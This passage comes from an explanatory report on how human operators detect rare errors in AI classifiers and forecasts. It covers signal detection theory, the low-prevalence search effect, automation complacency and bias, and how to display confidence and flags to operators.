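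In the malware results, even the best confidence score left more than two-thirds of each month's errors outside the 400 reviewed apps. Herzog and colleagues also found that, with some scores, conclusions were most often wrong where they should have been most reliable. One classifier had an overall error rate of about 8%, but among the 1% of apps that its novelty score rated most familiar, 16.8% of the conclusions were wrong. A reviewer who started with the least familiar apps would have reached these last.

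A ranking can also get worse over time. Another score's chance of ranking a random error as less certain than a random correct conclusion fell from 62% to 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. Malware changes quickly, so a plant's classifier might keep a useful ranking for longer, but its operator would have to check.

In the insulator example, suppose the classifier is 98% confident in all eight of its fog errors. Reviewing the 100 least confident conclusions each day would then find at most the other two errors. If the inspector used 20 of the 100 daily reviews for conclusions drawn at random, each fog error would have a 1% chance of being drawn. The chance of finding at least one fog error would be about 8% on any day and 91% over a month.

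Disagreement between models is a good way to find errors if the models make different ones. Suppose a second classifier also gets 10 photographs wrong each day, independently of the first. The two will disagree on about 20 photographs, and the inspector can find nearly all of both classifiers' errors by reviewing only those. But if the second classifier learned from the same photographs and makes the same eight errors in fog, the two will disagree on only about four, and the inspector will miss the eight fog errors because the classifiers agree on them.

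Models may well make the same errors, and comparing them would miss these. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, which tested models on questions about HIV treatment, found that models from one family agreed with each other more than with models from other families. Comparing unrelated models can produce too many disagreements to review. In the hospital study, agreement between models was close to chance, so a reviewer who followed up every disagreement would have had to look at a large share of the cases. Neither study measured how many errors comparing models finds.

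These comparisons count every error equally, though some errors do far more damage. Johnson divides AI systems by the severity of their consequences, and an operator can divide individual cases the same way. Suppose 60 of the day's photographs show insulators on the only line to a hospital, where a missed crack would do 50 times the usual harm. If the classifier errs on these at its average rate, reviewing all 60 finds 0.3 errors a day but prevents as much harm as catching 15 ordinary errors. By that measure, these reviews are a better use of the inspector's time than the 80 fog reviews, which find 6.4 errors.

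## How well people notice occasional errors

Real inspectors, unlike the one in the insulator example, miss some of the errors they look at, and they miss a larger share when errors are rare. An operator checking a system that is right 99.5% of the time is looking for an error that occurs once in 200 cases, usually while doing other work.

### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. Here, it assumes that each photograph gives the inspector an impression of how likely the classifier is to be wrong. The impression is unreliable, because a shadow can make a correct conclusion look doubtful and a hairline crack can look like dirt. The inspector flags the conclusion if the impression is stronger than some threshold. Flagging a wrong conclusion is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a correct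 conclusion is a false alarm.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the two quantities that the theory separates. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from a wrong conclusion and the average from a correct one, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the threshold, or how much evidence the observer demands. An analyst can calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

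d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 16% becomes −1 and 2.3% becomes −2. Suppose one inspector flags 84% of wrong conclusions and 16% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague flags 50% of wrong conclusions and 2.3% of correct ones, which gives the same d′ but a c of 1. The two are equally good at telling errors from correct conclusions, but the colleague wants more evidence before flagging a conclusion. A manager who counted only the errors caught would think the colleague was worse at telling them apart.

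The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what mistakes cost. Let p be the classifier's error rate. Flagging a conclusion is worthwhile when the expected cost of passing it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

p × P(evidence if wrong) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × P(evidence if correct) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing the two probabilities gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours an error. The rule is then to flag the conclusion when:

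Likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

With p = 0.005, (1 − p)/p is 0.995/0.005, or 199. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the inspector should flag a conclusion only when the evidence is more than 199 times as probable if the conclusion is wrong as if it is right. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1, and the inspector should flag a conclusion whenever the evidence is more probable if the conclusion is wrong than if it is right.

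The next table applies the rule to the day's 2,000 photographs, 10 of which the classifier gets wrong. It assumes that the inspector looks at every photograph and that the inspector's impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Errors caught (d′ = 2) | False alarms (d′ = 2) | Errors caught (d′ = 3) | False alarms (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
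| Equal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 20 times | 4.4 | 31 | 7.7 | 23 |
| 199 times | 8.4 | 316 | 9.3 | 133 |

With equal costs and a d′ of 2, even the ideal inspector catches only one error in twenty, so a low catch rate need not mean poor eyesight or carelessness. A company that wants most errors caught has to either make clear to the inspector that misses are expensive and accept hundreds of false alarms, or provide better evidence, such as a second photograph from another angle. Better evidence is the more attractive choice because raising d′ from 2 to 3 catches more errors in every row and, except with equal costs, also reduces false alarms.

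People do not set their thresholds this precisely. In an experiment described in *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, one category was more common than the other, and the ideal likelihood-ratio threshold was 3. Participants' thresholds averaged 1.34 if they had learned the task by giving answers and 1.15 if they had learned it by watching, and both averages moved towards 3 with practice. Participants adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, so an inspector facing a one-in-200 error rate might likewise flag more than the equal-cost rule recommends. The experiment doesn't show how much more, because even its rarer category was common.

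### Searching for rare targets

In laboratory studies of visual search, people look for a target among similar objects, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original result by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later researchers found that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

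Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches for rare targets and searches for targets present about half the time. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, with their threshold rising by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell targets from other objects, changed by an average of 0.13, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

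The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most experiments with rare targets used rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, but real rates can be lower. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, which is close to the insulator classifier's error rate. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts where the gap in target frequency was larger, so the effect at 0.5% is unlikely to be small.

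Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every image whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. They suggest that a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people that targets are scarce. In a road-hazard experiment they cite, the rare-target effect appeared only when participants received feedback. An operator who watches a forecast or a classifier prove correct 199 times in a row similarly learns that errors are rare, which complicates the design of review routines. Summary feedback after a block of images had no reliable effect on the threshold, but this is based on only six estimates from a single publication.

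Operators need to see outcomes to know how reliable the system is, but these findings suggest that a summary once a shift, with missed errors shown prominently, may be safer than a tick beside every output. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which summaries that exaggerated the number of misses made people flag too much instead of too little. A summary for operators must be accurate to serve as a track record, but it can still list the misses first. Participants in all these studies received feedback on their own decisions, not on a learned system's outputs, so applying the results to reviewing AI predictions is an inference.

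People also search less thoroughly as targets become rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that it is clear. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets present in either 10% or 50% of images and tracked when their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. This seems to conflict with the pooled result, since inattention should lower sensitivity. But the two may overlap, because someone who isn't paying attention will usually answer that nothing is there, which reduces hits and false alarms together and looks partly like a higher threshold.

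The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and few remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Planted test cases, covered in the section on running reviews, use a similar idea. Rewards can also help, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, though rarity had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

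### Attention over a long watch

Apart from the rarity of errors, time on watch also affects how well people notice them. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements, and they detected fewer of them as the session went on. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, can begin quickly. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which most images stay on the screen for 0.8 seconds and about one in ten stays for 1.12 seconds. People asked to report the longer-lasting images get measurably worse within three minutes.

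A falling detection rate could mean that people have become less able to see errors or more reluctant to report them. The false-alarm rate distinguishes the two. Suppose an operator starts a shift catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 5% of correct predictions, and ends it catching 60% of errors. If false alarms have fallen to about 1%, the operator's sensitivity (d′) is unchanged, but they are demanding more evidence before reporting an error. If false alarms have risen to about 15%, sensitivity has dropped from 2.5 to 1.3. A break might help a tired operator, while one who is reluctant to report errors may need to be told that false alarms are acceptable.

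Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that many vigilance experiments cannot be used to make this distinction, because participants raise so few false alarms that the rate can hardly fall further. Most control rooms would have the same problem, because an operator who wrongly questions the forecast once a month does not provide enough data to calculate either quantity.

Vigilance research also applies better to some kinds of review than to others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in classic vigilance tasks disappear, whereas a medical image stays in view until the examiner moves on. A brief jump in a forecast on a live display disappears, like the movement of the clock hand. The insulator photographs stay in view, like the mammograms, so the inspector can slow down or look again. For that inspector, the rarity of errors is probably a larger threat than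 the length of the watch.

### Monitoring automation that usually works

In the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America tested how well people notice the failures of an automated monitor. Their first report (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*) describes 24 adults aged 19 to 43 using a flight simulator that ran three tasks at once. The participants did two of the tasks, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. A computer did the third, watching four meters for readings that drifted out of range.

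Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer reset the meter. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The participants knew the automation was not completely reliable. Their instructions were to supervise it but focus on steering and fuel.

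The automation's reliability was constant for half of the participants. For six of them, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block, and for the other six it caught 9 (56.25%). For the other half of the participants, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Each person completed four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters turned the automation off without warning for the last 20 minutes.

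The variable-reliability group soon caught over 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the constant-reliability group stayed far below that. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives averages of 82% and 33%, respectively. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in each of the eleven later blocks. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but never reached the other group's level.

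*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives the fuller account, covering 40 people in two experiments. It reports that the substantial difference began at about 20 minutes. In the additional experiment, where monitoring the meters was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. People could see the failures, and missed them only when other work competed for their attention.

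The group with changing reliability did well, but this doesn't show that occasional errors keep people alert, because the automation failed often. It missed seven malfunctions in each bad ten-minute block and two in each good one, so participants were never more than ten minutes from a burst of failures. A classifier that errs once in 200 cases, or a forecast that goes wrong for two hours a month, is much more like the constant condition, but with far fewer failures to keep the operator watching. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that complacency could limit performance even when automation is 99% to 100% reliable.

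Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between participants whose automation was always 87.5% reliable and those whose automation was always 56.25% reliable. They conclude that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability within that range. But each subgroup had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the rare-error case in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), where the automation failed once in a half-hour session. People were less likely to notice the failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and they did worse when they had several tasks to perform than when they had a simple display to watch. Each person had only one failure to detect, so the experiment can't separate sensitivity from threshold. It does show that the decline over time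 doesn't depend on having seen many failures.

How well people cope when automation fails also depends on what the automation does. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and supported the lumberjack effect described earlier. More automation improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. It also reduced workload and situation awareness. The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. In the grid example, this is the step from forecasting 9,400 megawatts to recommending which power stations to run. An operator who still has to turn a forecast into a schedule has more reason to think about the number than one who only approves a schedule.

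### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures alone do not show complacency. An operator with several things to watch can't watch them all continuously. The best strategy is to check each one as often as its rate of change and importance justify, which for a reliable automated task is not often. An operator who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss any failure that begins and ends between two checks.

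The 1992 experiment shows how strong the objection is. Faults that participants missed corrected themselves after ten seconds. If people recognised every fault they saw, a participant who glanced at the meters every 12 seconds would catch about 83% of them, and one who glanced every 30 seconds would catch about 33%. Those figures almost match the two groups' averages. Because the instructions told participants to concentrate on the other tasks, and missed faults corrected themselves, a participant who looked only every 30 seconds could reasonably have decided that the meters were not worth more attention.

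The variable-reliability group caught far more failures without doing worse at steering or fuel management, which counts against this defence. If the constant-reliability group could have done the same, its members were not making the best use of their attention. They may have saved mental effort, though, which the experiment did not measure.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey answer the objection by defining complacency in terms of attention. They call an operator complacent if the operator checks the automation less often than some standard requires and this harms the system's performance. Researchers can test this by tracking people's eyes instead of counting misses. The review cites a study in which air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at the radar display less. It also discusses people who looked at the right information but did not take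 it in, a problem that no rule about how often to look would prevent.

Eye tracking answers part of the objection. It can show, for example, that an operator looked every 30 seconds, but someone still has to work out that the right interval was 12 seconds. Without that calculation, an investigator who calls an operator complacent after an accident is judging by the outcome. Whether the operator was complacent matters less to a person designing the job, because a missed failure does as much damage even when the operator looked as often as they should have. The designer can change the workload, add an alarm or change what the automation does.

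### Experiments with AI advice

Learned systems often give advice on a specific case, which a person then accepts or rejects. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured how wrong advice affected doctors' diagnoses. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference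 was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

The trial clearly measures how much bad advice harms doctors' performance, but it cannot show whether they would have done better without AI, since both groups had it. In the altered group, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, far more than a usable system would produce. Rarer errors could be harder to spot, as research on visual search suggests.

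The effect was smaller when specialists first reached their own conclusion. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. Their overall performance improved, but in 7% of cases they abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse. Committing to an answer first may have protected the experts, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

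Rejecting more AI advice does not always improve results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to how people decide whether to accept or reject advice. It distinguishes discrimination ability, which is how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice, from response bias, which is their general tendency to accept or reject it. In this model, a tendency to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

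Suppose a system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and an operator rejects 60% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its correct ones. If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right answer and rejecting a correct output always leads to a wrong one, the operator corrects 30 errors and introduces about 48, so the number of correct answers falls to about 932. To break even, the operator would have to reject no more than about 3% of the correct outputs. Operators face this version of the one-in-200 error problem whenever a good system makes a surprising claim. As with the inspector, the answer changes if an uncaught error does much more damage than a needless correction.

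The design of AI advice can also change how much evidence people demand without changing their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh evidence for different hypotheses. The two can produce identical accuracy and similar rates of agreement with the system, but affect how much evidence people demand differently, which leads to different errors. An organisation that evaluates a new tool by its users' accuracy would not detect this difference unless it also counted their misses and false alarms separately.

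Looking for more evidence may not correct a wrong belief either. In the two studies reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In one study, participants who researched the question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. An operator can likewise become more confident in a doubtful forecast by checking it only against indicators that agree with it.

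All of these experiments took place outside industrial control rooms. A doctor given six written cases expects each one to need thought, while a grid operator may receive hundreds of forecasts in a week, between alarms and telephone calls. The older flight-simulator experiments are closer to that workload, but they used much simpler automation.

### Expertise, training, accountability and warnings

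Expertise gives partial protection at best. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far rare targets shifted their thresholds, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that experts were not immune to the shifts it studied. But in a mammography experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that experience did help. When an AI system suggested the wrong category rather than the correct one, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

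These results are compatible if expertise raises sensitivity but doesn't stop the threshold from shifting when targets are rare. An experienced radiologist can better tell when a particular suggestion is wrong, and so overrules it more often. But after years of screening, the same radiologist still comes to expect very few cancers. In a plant, this would mean that senior operators judge a suspicious output better once they examine it but are no more likely to examine it.

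Evidence on training also conflicts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from adding confidence scores to outputs (covered in the next section). Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of relevant training and were still less accurate when given wrong advice, but there was no untrained group to show how much worse they might have done without it.

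Letting people experience failures looks more promising than telling them about failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. The experiment is small, but its task is closer to plant operation than most tasks described here.

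Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. An operator whose managers measure only response time has no comparable reason to check the AI's predictions.

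General warnings have a poor record. The flight-simulator participants knew that the automation was imperfect, and so did the people who grew more confident in wrong answers after doing research. Saying that the system "may make mistakes" doesn't change the likelihood ratio for any given output. A warning that the insulator classifier is unreliable in fog is more useful. If the classifier mislabels 8 of 100 fog photographs, the equal-cost threshold for those photographs falls from 199 to 11.5, which gives the inspector a good reason to examine them more closely.

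### Oversight as a detection task

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory as part of a general framework for human oversight of AI. They describe monitoring as accumulating evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. They say that for this to work, the people responsible must have the relevant information, be able to notice it, and interpret it correctly.

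Each condition can fail separately. If the language-model tool that summarises 300 alarms leaves one out, an operator who sees only the summary cannot find the missing alarm, however closely they read. If the raw log is open on another screen, the information is available, but the operator may not notice one alarm among 300 similar lines. An operator who does notice the omission may misinterpret it, assuming that the tool left the alarm out because it was unimportant. A training course would address only this last failure and perhaps part of the second.

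Gaube and colleagues add that a person can intervene only if they are able to act and a workable action exists. An operator who correctly doubts the forecast but has no authority to schedule another turbine cannot act on that doubt. The researchers warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

The framework also assigns review on fast and slow timescales to different people. This suits the evidence on rare errors, because an analyst reading a month of logged outcomes does not have to catch a brief failure during a busy shift. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities. They have not tested whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

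They say people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. The experiments support this, although people in the 1993 study monitored well when they had nothing else to do, which is true of few operators. If a control room depends on someone noticing one-in-200 errors during ordinary work, that person is likely to miss many of them, even if they are skilled and conscientious.

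## Showing operators confidence, past accuracy and changes

A display can help operators decide which outputs to check by showing how reliable each one is likely to be. It can show the system's confidence in the output, its past accuracy under similar conditions, what has changed since the previous output, and whether the present case resembles the system's training data.

### Live information and explanations

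In the conference slides *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) distinguishes transparency, which is real-time information about the system's state built into the operator's display, from explainability, which often looks backward at why the system produced an output. In a webinar, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, she describes explanations as mainly a way to build mental models. For example, at 17:30 a grid operator needs to see that the load forecast for 18:00 has been about 290 megawatts too low all week. An explanation of how the model underestimates air conditioning is more useful the next morning, when the operator has time to read it.

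*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) uses "explanation" more broadly. Its framework has three levels, which match Endsley's levels of situation awareness: what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do if its inputs changed. Knowing why a system did something is often not enough to predict what it will do next. An operator may know that heat raised the forecast but not how much another two degrees would add, so the display should show that figure. Sanneman and Shah treat reliability separately, as information people need to trust a system to the right degree.

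Specialists disagree about how much of this information an operator can use while working. The National Academies committee expects people to rely on live displays when time is short. It also reports the opposing view that people in demanding situations are too overloaded to evaluate an AI system, and should instead learn about its performance in training, briefings and debriefings. The committee leaves the question to further research.

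### Confidence in the current output

A classifier usually calculates a score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into percentages with the softmax function:

Confidence in answer k = e^(z_k) ÷ Σ e^(z_j)

If the insulator classifier gives "sound" a score of 4 and "cracked" a score of 0, its confidence in "sound" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%. For a load forecast, engineers can run the model on many possible weather scenarios for tomorrow and display the range that contains the middle 80% of the results. They can also ask a language model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer.

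The operator can use a range directly to set reserve. If the 80% range around a prediction of 9,400 megawatts ends at 9,600, another 200 megawatts of reserve covers the upper end, but if it ends at 9,900, the operator needs another 500.

Softmax always divides 100% among the answers on the classifier's list, so a photograph of a bird's nest could be labelled "sound" with 98% confidence. A range based on different weather forecasts leaves out errors in the model itself and will stay narrow if every run uses the same outdated count of solar panels. Analysts can correct the percentages with a calibration table, but the table doesn't show which confident outputs are wrong.

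A single percentage also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. The National Academies committee cites a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, what they mean, what will happen next and whether a decision will work. An operator who sees only "70%" doesn't know whether to check a sensor or wait for a better weather forecast. Adding "temperature feed three hours old" to the display would point the operator to the sensor.

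### Track record under similar conditions

Software can search the prediction log for cases like the present one. On a hot Thursday, the display might show "Weekday evenings above 30 °C: 12 forecasts, 9 too low, average error −210 MW." The operator could then plan for 9,610 megawatts instead of 9,400. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a partly self-driving car that learned mostly from motorway driving. Its driver needs to trust it less on city streets, but an average over all journeys would not show that.

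Narrow conditions leave small samples. If the log holds 12 similar cases and all 12 outputs were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%. Analysts can reduce this problem by combining the record for the condition with the overall record:

Adjusted error rate = (errors in the group + k × overall error rate) ÷ (cases in the group + k)

Here k is the weight given to the overall rate, measured in cases. Suppose the insulator classifier has made 3 errors in 20 fog photographs and is wrong in 0.5% of all photographs. The raw error rate in fog is 15%, but with k = 20 the adjusted rate is (3 + 0.1)/40, or about 8%. As more fog photographs arrive, the overall rate matters less. An analyst can choose k by testing which value best predicts the next month's errors.

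The display should also show the number of cases, because 8% from 20 photographs is much less certain than 8% from 2,000. Analysts should choose the conditions in advance, because software that searches hundreds of conditions for the worst record will find some that look bad by chance. Records from before an update may be misleading, since they describe an earlier version of the model.

### Changes since the previous output

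If the forecast for 18:00 rises from 9,400 to 9,520 megawatts between 06:00 and noon, the operator will want to know why. In the thesis *Why did the prediction change?*, Wang (2024) studied this problem for models that predict brake-pad failures in turbines, and proposed explanations based on changes in the input values, the predictions and each input's contribution.

One way to calculate the contributions is to replace the morning's inputs with the noon inputs one at a time. Suppose only the temperature and cloud forecasts have changed. Updating temperature first adds 90 megawatts, and updating cloud then adds 30. In the other order, cloud adds 50 and temperature adds 70. The order matters because the effect of temperature in this model depends on cloud. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each input's contribution over every possible order. Temperature gets 80 megawatts and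 cloud gets 40, which add up to the total change of 120. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually approximates the average.

The operator can then check the input that mattered most. If one weather station reports 41 °C and its neighbours report 31 °C, the forecast probably rose because of a faulty sensor. If engineers have retrained the model since the morning, the software should first run the old version on the new inputs. If the old version gives 9,470 megawatts, the weather accounts for 70 of the extra 120 megawatts and the retraining for 50.

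These contributions show how the model calculated its forecast, not what caused the demand. When two inputs such as temperature and humidity rise together, the model may attribute almost all of the effect to either one. A forecast can also be wrong even when its explanation is sensible. For example, the model can correctly raise its forecast for heat and still be 300 megawatts too low. If a frozen weather feed keeps the forecast at 9,400 megawatts all day, there will be no change for the display to explain.

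### Unfamiliar cases

A common way to calculate a novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance d from the training data, which takes account of inputs that usually move together. For two inputs a and b, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation r:

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose that in summer the temperature and the previous day's peak load have a correlation of 0.8, and today's temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If yesterday's peak was also 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is 1.6, which is unremarkable. If yesterday was a public holiday and its peak was that far below average, d is 4.7. Each value is ordinary on its own, but if the inputs are normally distributed, a combination this unusual occurs on about one day in 77,000.

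The operator can treat such a forecast as untested, compare it with the fallback and hold more reserve. But some unfamiliar cases are easy to predict, and a model can still be wrong about familiar ones. In the malware study, one classifier was wrong unusually often about the apps that its novelty score rated most familiar. Like the input tests described earlier, a novelty score can't detect a change in anything it doesn't measure, such as the number of rooftop solar panels.

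### Experiments with these displays

The most encouraging result comes from a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, described by the National Academies committee, in which participants could accept or reject an automated agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to a basic display increased correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty increased correct acceptance by another 2% and correct rejection by another 14%, so the uncertainty information helped mainly when the agent was wrong. Participants did not report a higher workload.

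The other results the committee reports are mixed. A 15-study review by Wickens and colleagues supports using transparency to reduce the problems people have when taking over from automation. In one experiment, uncertainty displays improved takeovers but increased workload, and several experiments found no increase in trust. Trust is a poor measure of success, because operators should trust unreliable outputs less. In a 1990 experiment by Selcon, people took longer to decide when the system's stated confidence was high.

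The committee cites evidence that explanations can also make people rely too much on automation, even when the explanations add no meaningful information. Showing a reason beside every output could therefore make a wrong output more convincing.

Another approach is to show operators the information the AI used. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked 90 people online to approve or abort simulated Mars landings with advice from an AI system. Some participants saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle behind the proposed landing path. Before they saw the AI's answer, their choices generally matched it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people without this information. After seeing the answer, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the people without the information had changed their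 minds more often.

Srivastava and colleagues interpret participants' switches to the AI's answer as over-reliance, although their simulated AI was always right and every such switch corrected a mistake. The experiment shows that context helps people reach the right answer themselves, but it didn't test whether context helps them catch an AI error.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested both reliable and unreliable AI on a similar planning task. Showing people the information behind the AI's proposals made them less prone to over-rely on it and improved the team's final performance when the AI was unreliable, but it also increased their workload. When the AI was always right, people who had to interact more with the proposed solution understood the situation less well, worked harder and trusted the AI less. With unreliable AI, the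 extra interaction seemed to help. An operator whose system is right 99.5% of the time would face the drawbacks of that extra step on almost every output.

These experiments are also hard to apply to rare errors. Each participant in the Mars study completed ten trials, so with one error in 200 outputs, only about one participant in 20 would have seen an error. Experimenters have to make errors much more common to study them, and people who often see errors may read a confidence display more carefully than people who almost never see one.

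### Flagging doubtful outputs

Instead of showing confidence beside every output, software can flag only the doubtful ones. Suppose a flag catches 90% of the insulator classifier's errors and wrongly marks 5% of its correct outputs. The classifier makes 10 errors in 2,000 photographs a day, so the software flags 9 of the errors and about 99 of the 1,990 correct outputs. About 9 of the day's 108 flags are right, or one in 12. In general:

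Share of flags that are right = ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the classifier's error rate, h is the share of errors flagged and f is the share of correct outputs flagged. As with the overload warnings, most flags are false alarms because the problem is rare.

Whether one correct flag in 12 is good enough depends on how people use the flags. An inspector who reviews the 108 flagged photographs finds nine errors, while 108 photographs drawn at random would contain about half an error on average. A control-room operator who has to stop other work for each flag would stop unnecessarily 11 times out of 12.

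A flag like this also doesn't justify rejecting an output without looking at the photograph. It is 18 times as likely to appear on a wrong output as on a correct one (90% divided by 5%). By the rule in the previous section, an operator who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad needs a ratio above 199 to reject an output. The flag does justify examining the photograph, which may provide the rest of the evidence.

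Operators who find that most flags are false may start to ignore them. Checking 108 flags at two minutes each takes more than three and a half hours, so operators may have to ignore some. An operator who checks a random quarter of the flags will find only two or three of the nine flagged errors. The table shows how stricter or more accurate flags compare.

| Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Flags a day | Right flags | Share right |
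|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 108 | 9 | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 16 | 6 | 38% |

The threshold in the bottom row misses four errors a day instead of one. But an operator who examines all 16 flags finds six errors, more than twice as many as an operator who examines a quarter of the 108. Designers should therefore choose the threshold based on how many flags people will actually examine. They can reserve an audible alarm for doubtful outputs with severe consequences, such as those on the hospital's power line, and put the rest in a ranked list for the inspector.

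Flags also affect how people treat unflagged outputs. In the example, about 1,890 photographs have no flag and only one of them is wrong, so the inspector can reasonably check them less. The inspector still needs to review some of them at random to find new kinds of error that the flag can't detect.

### A monitor for brain haemorrhages

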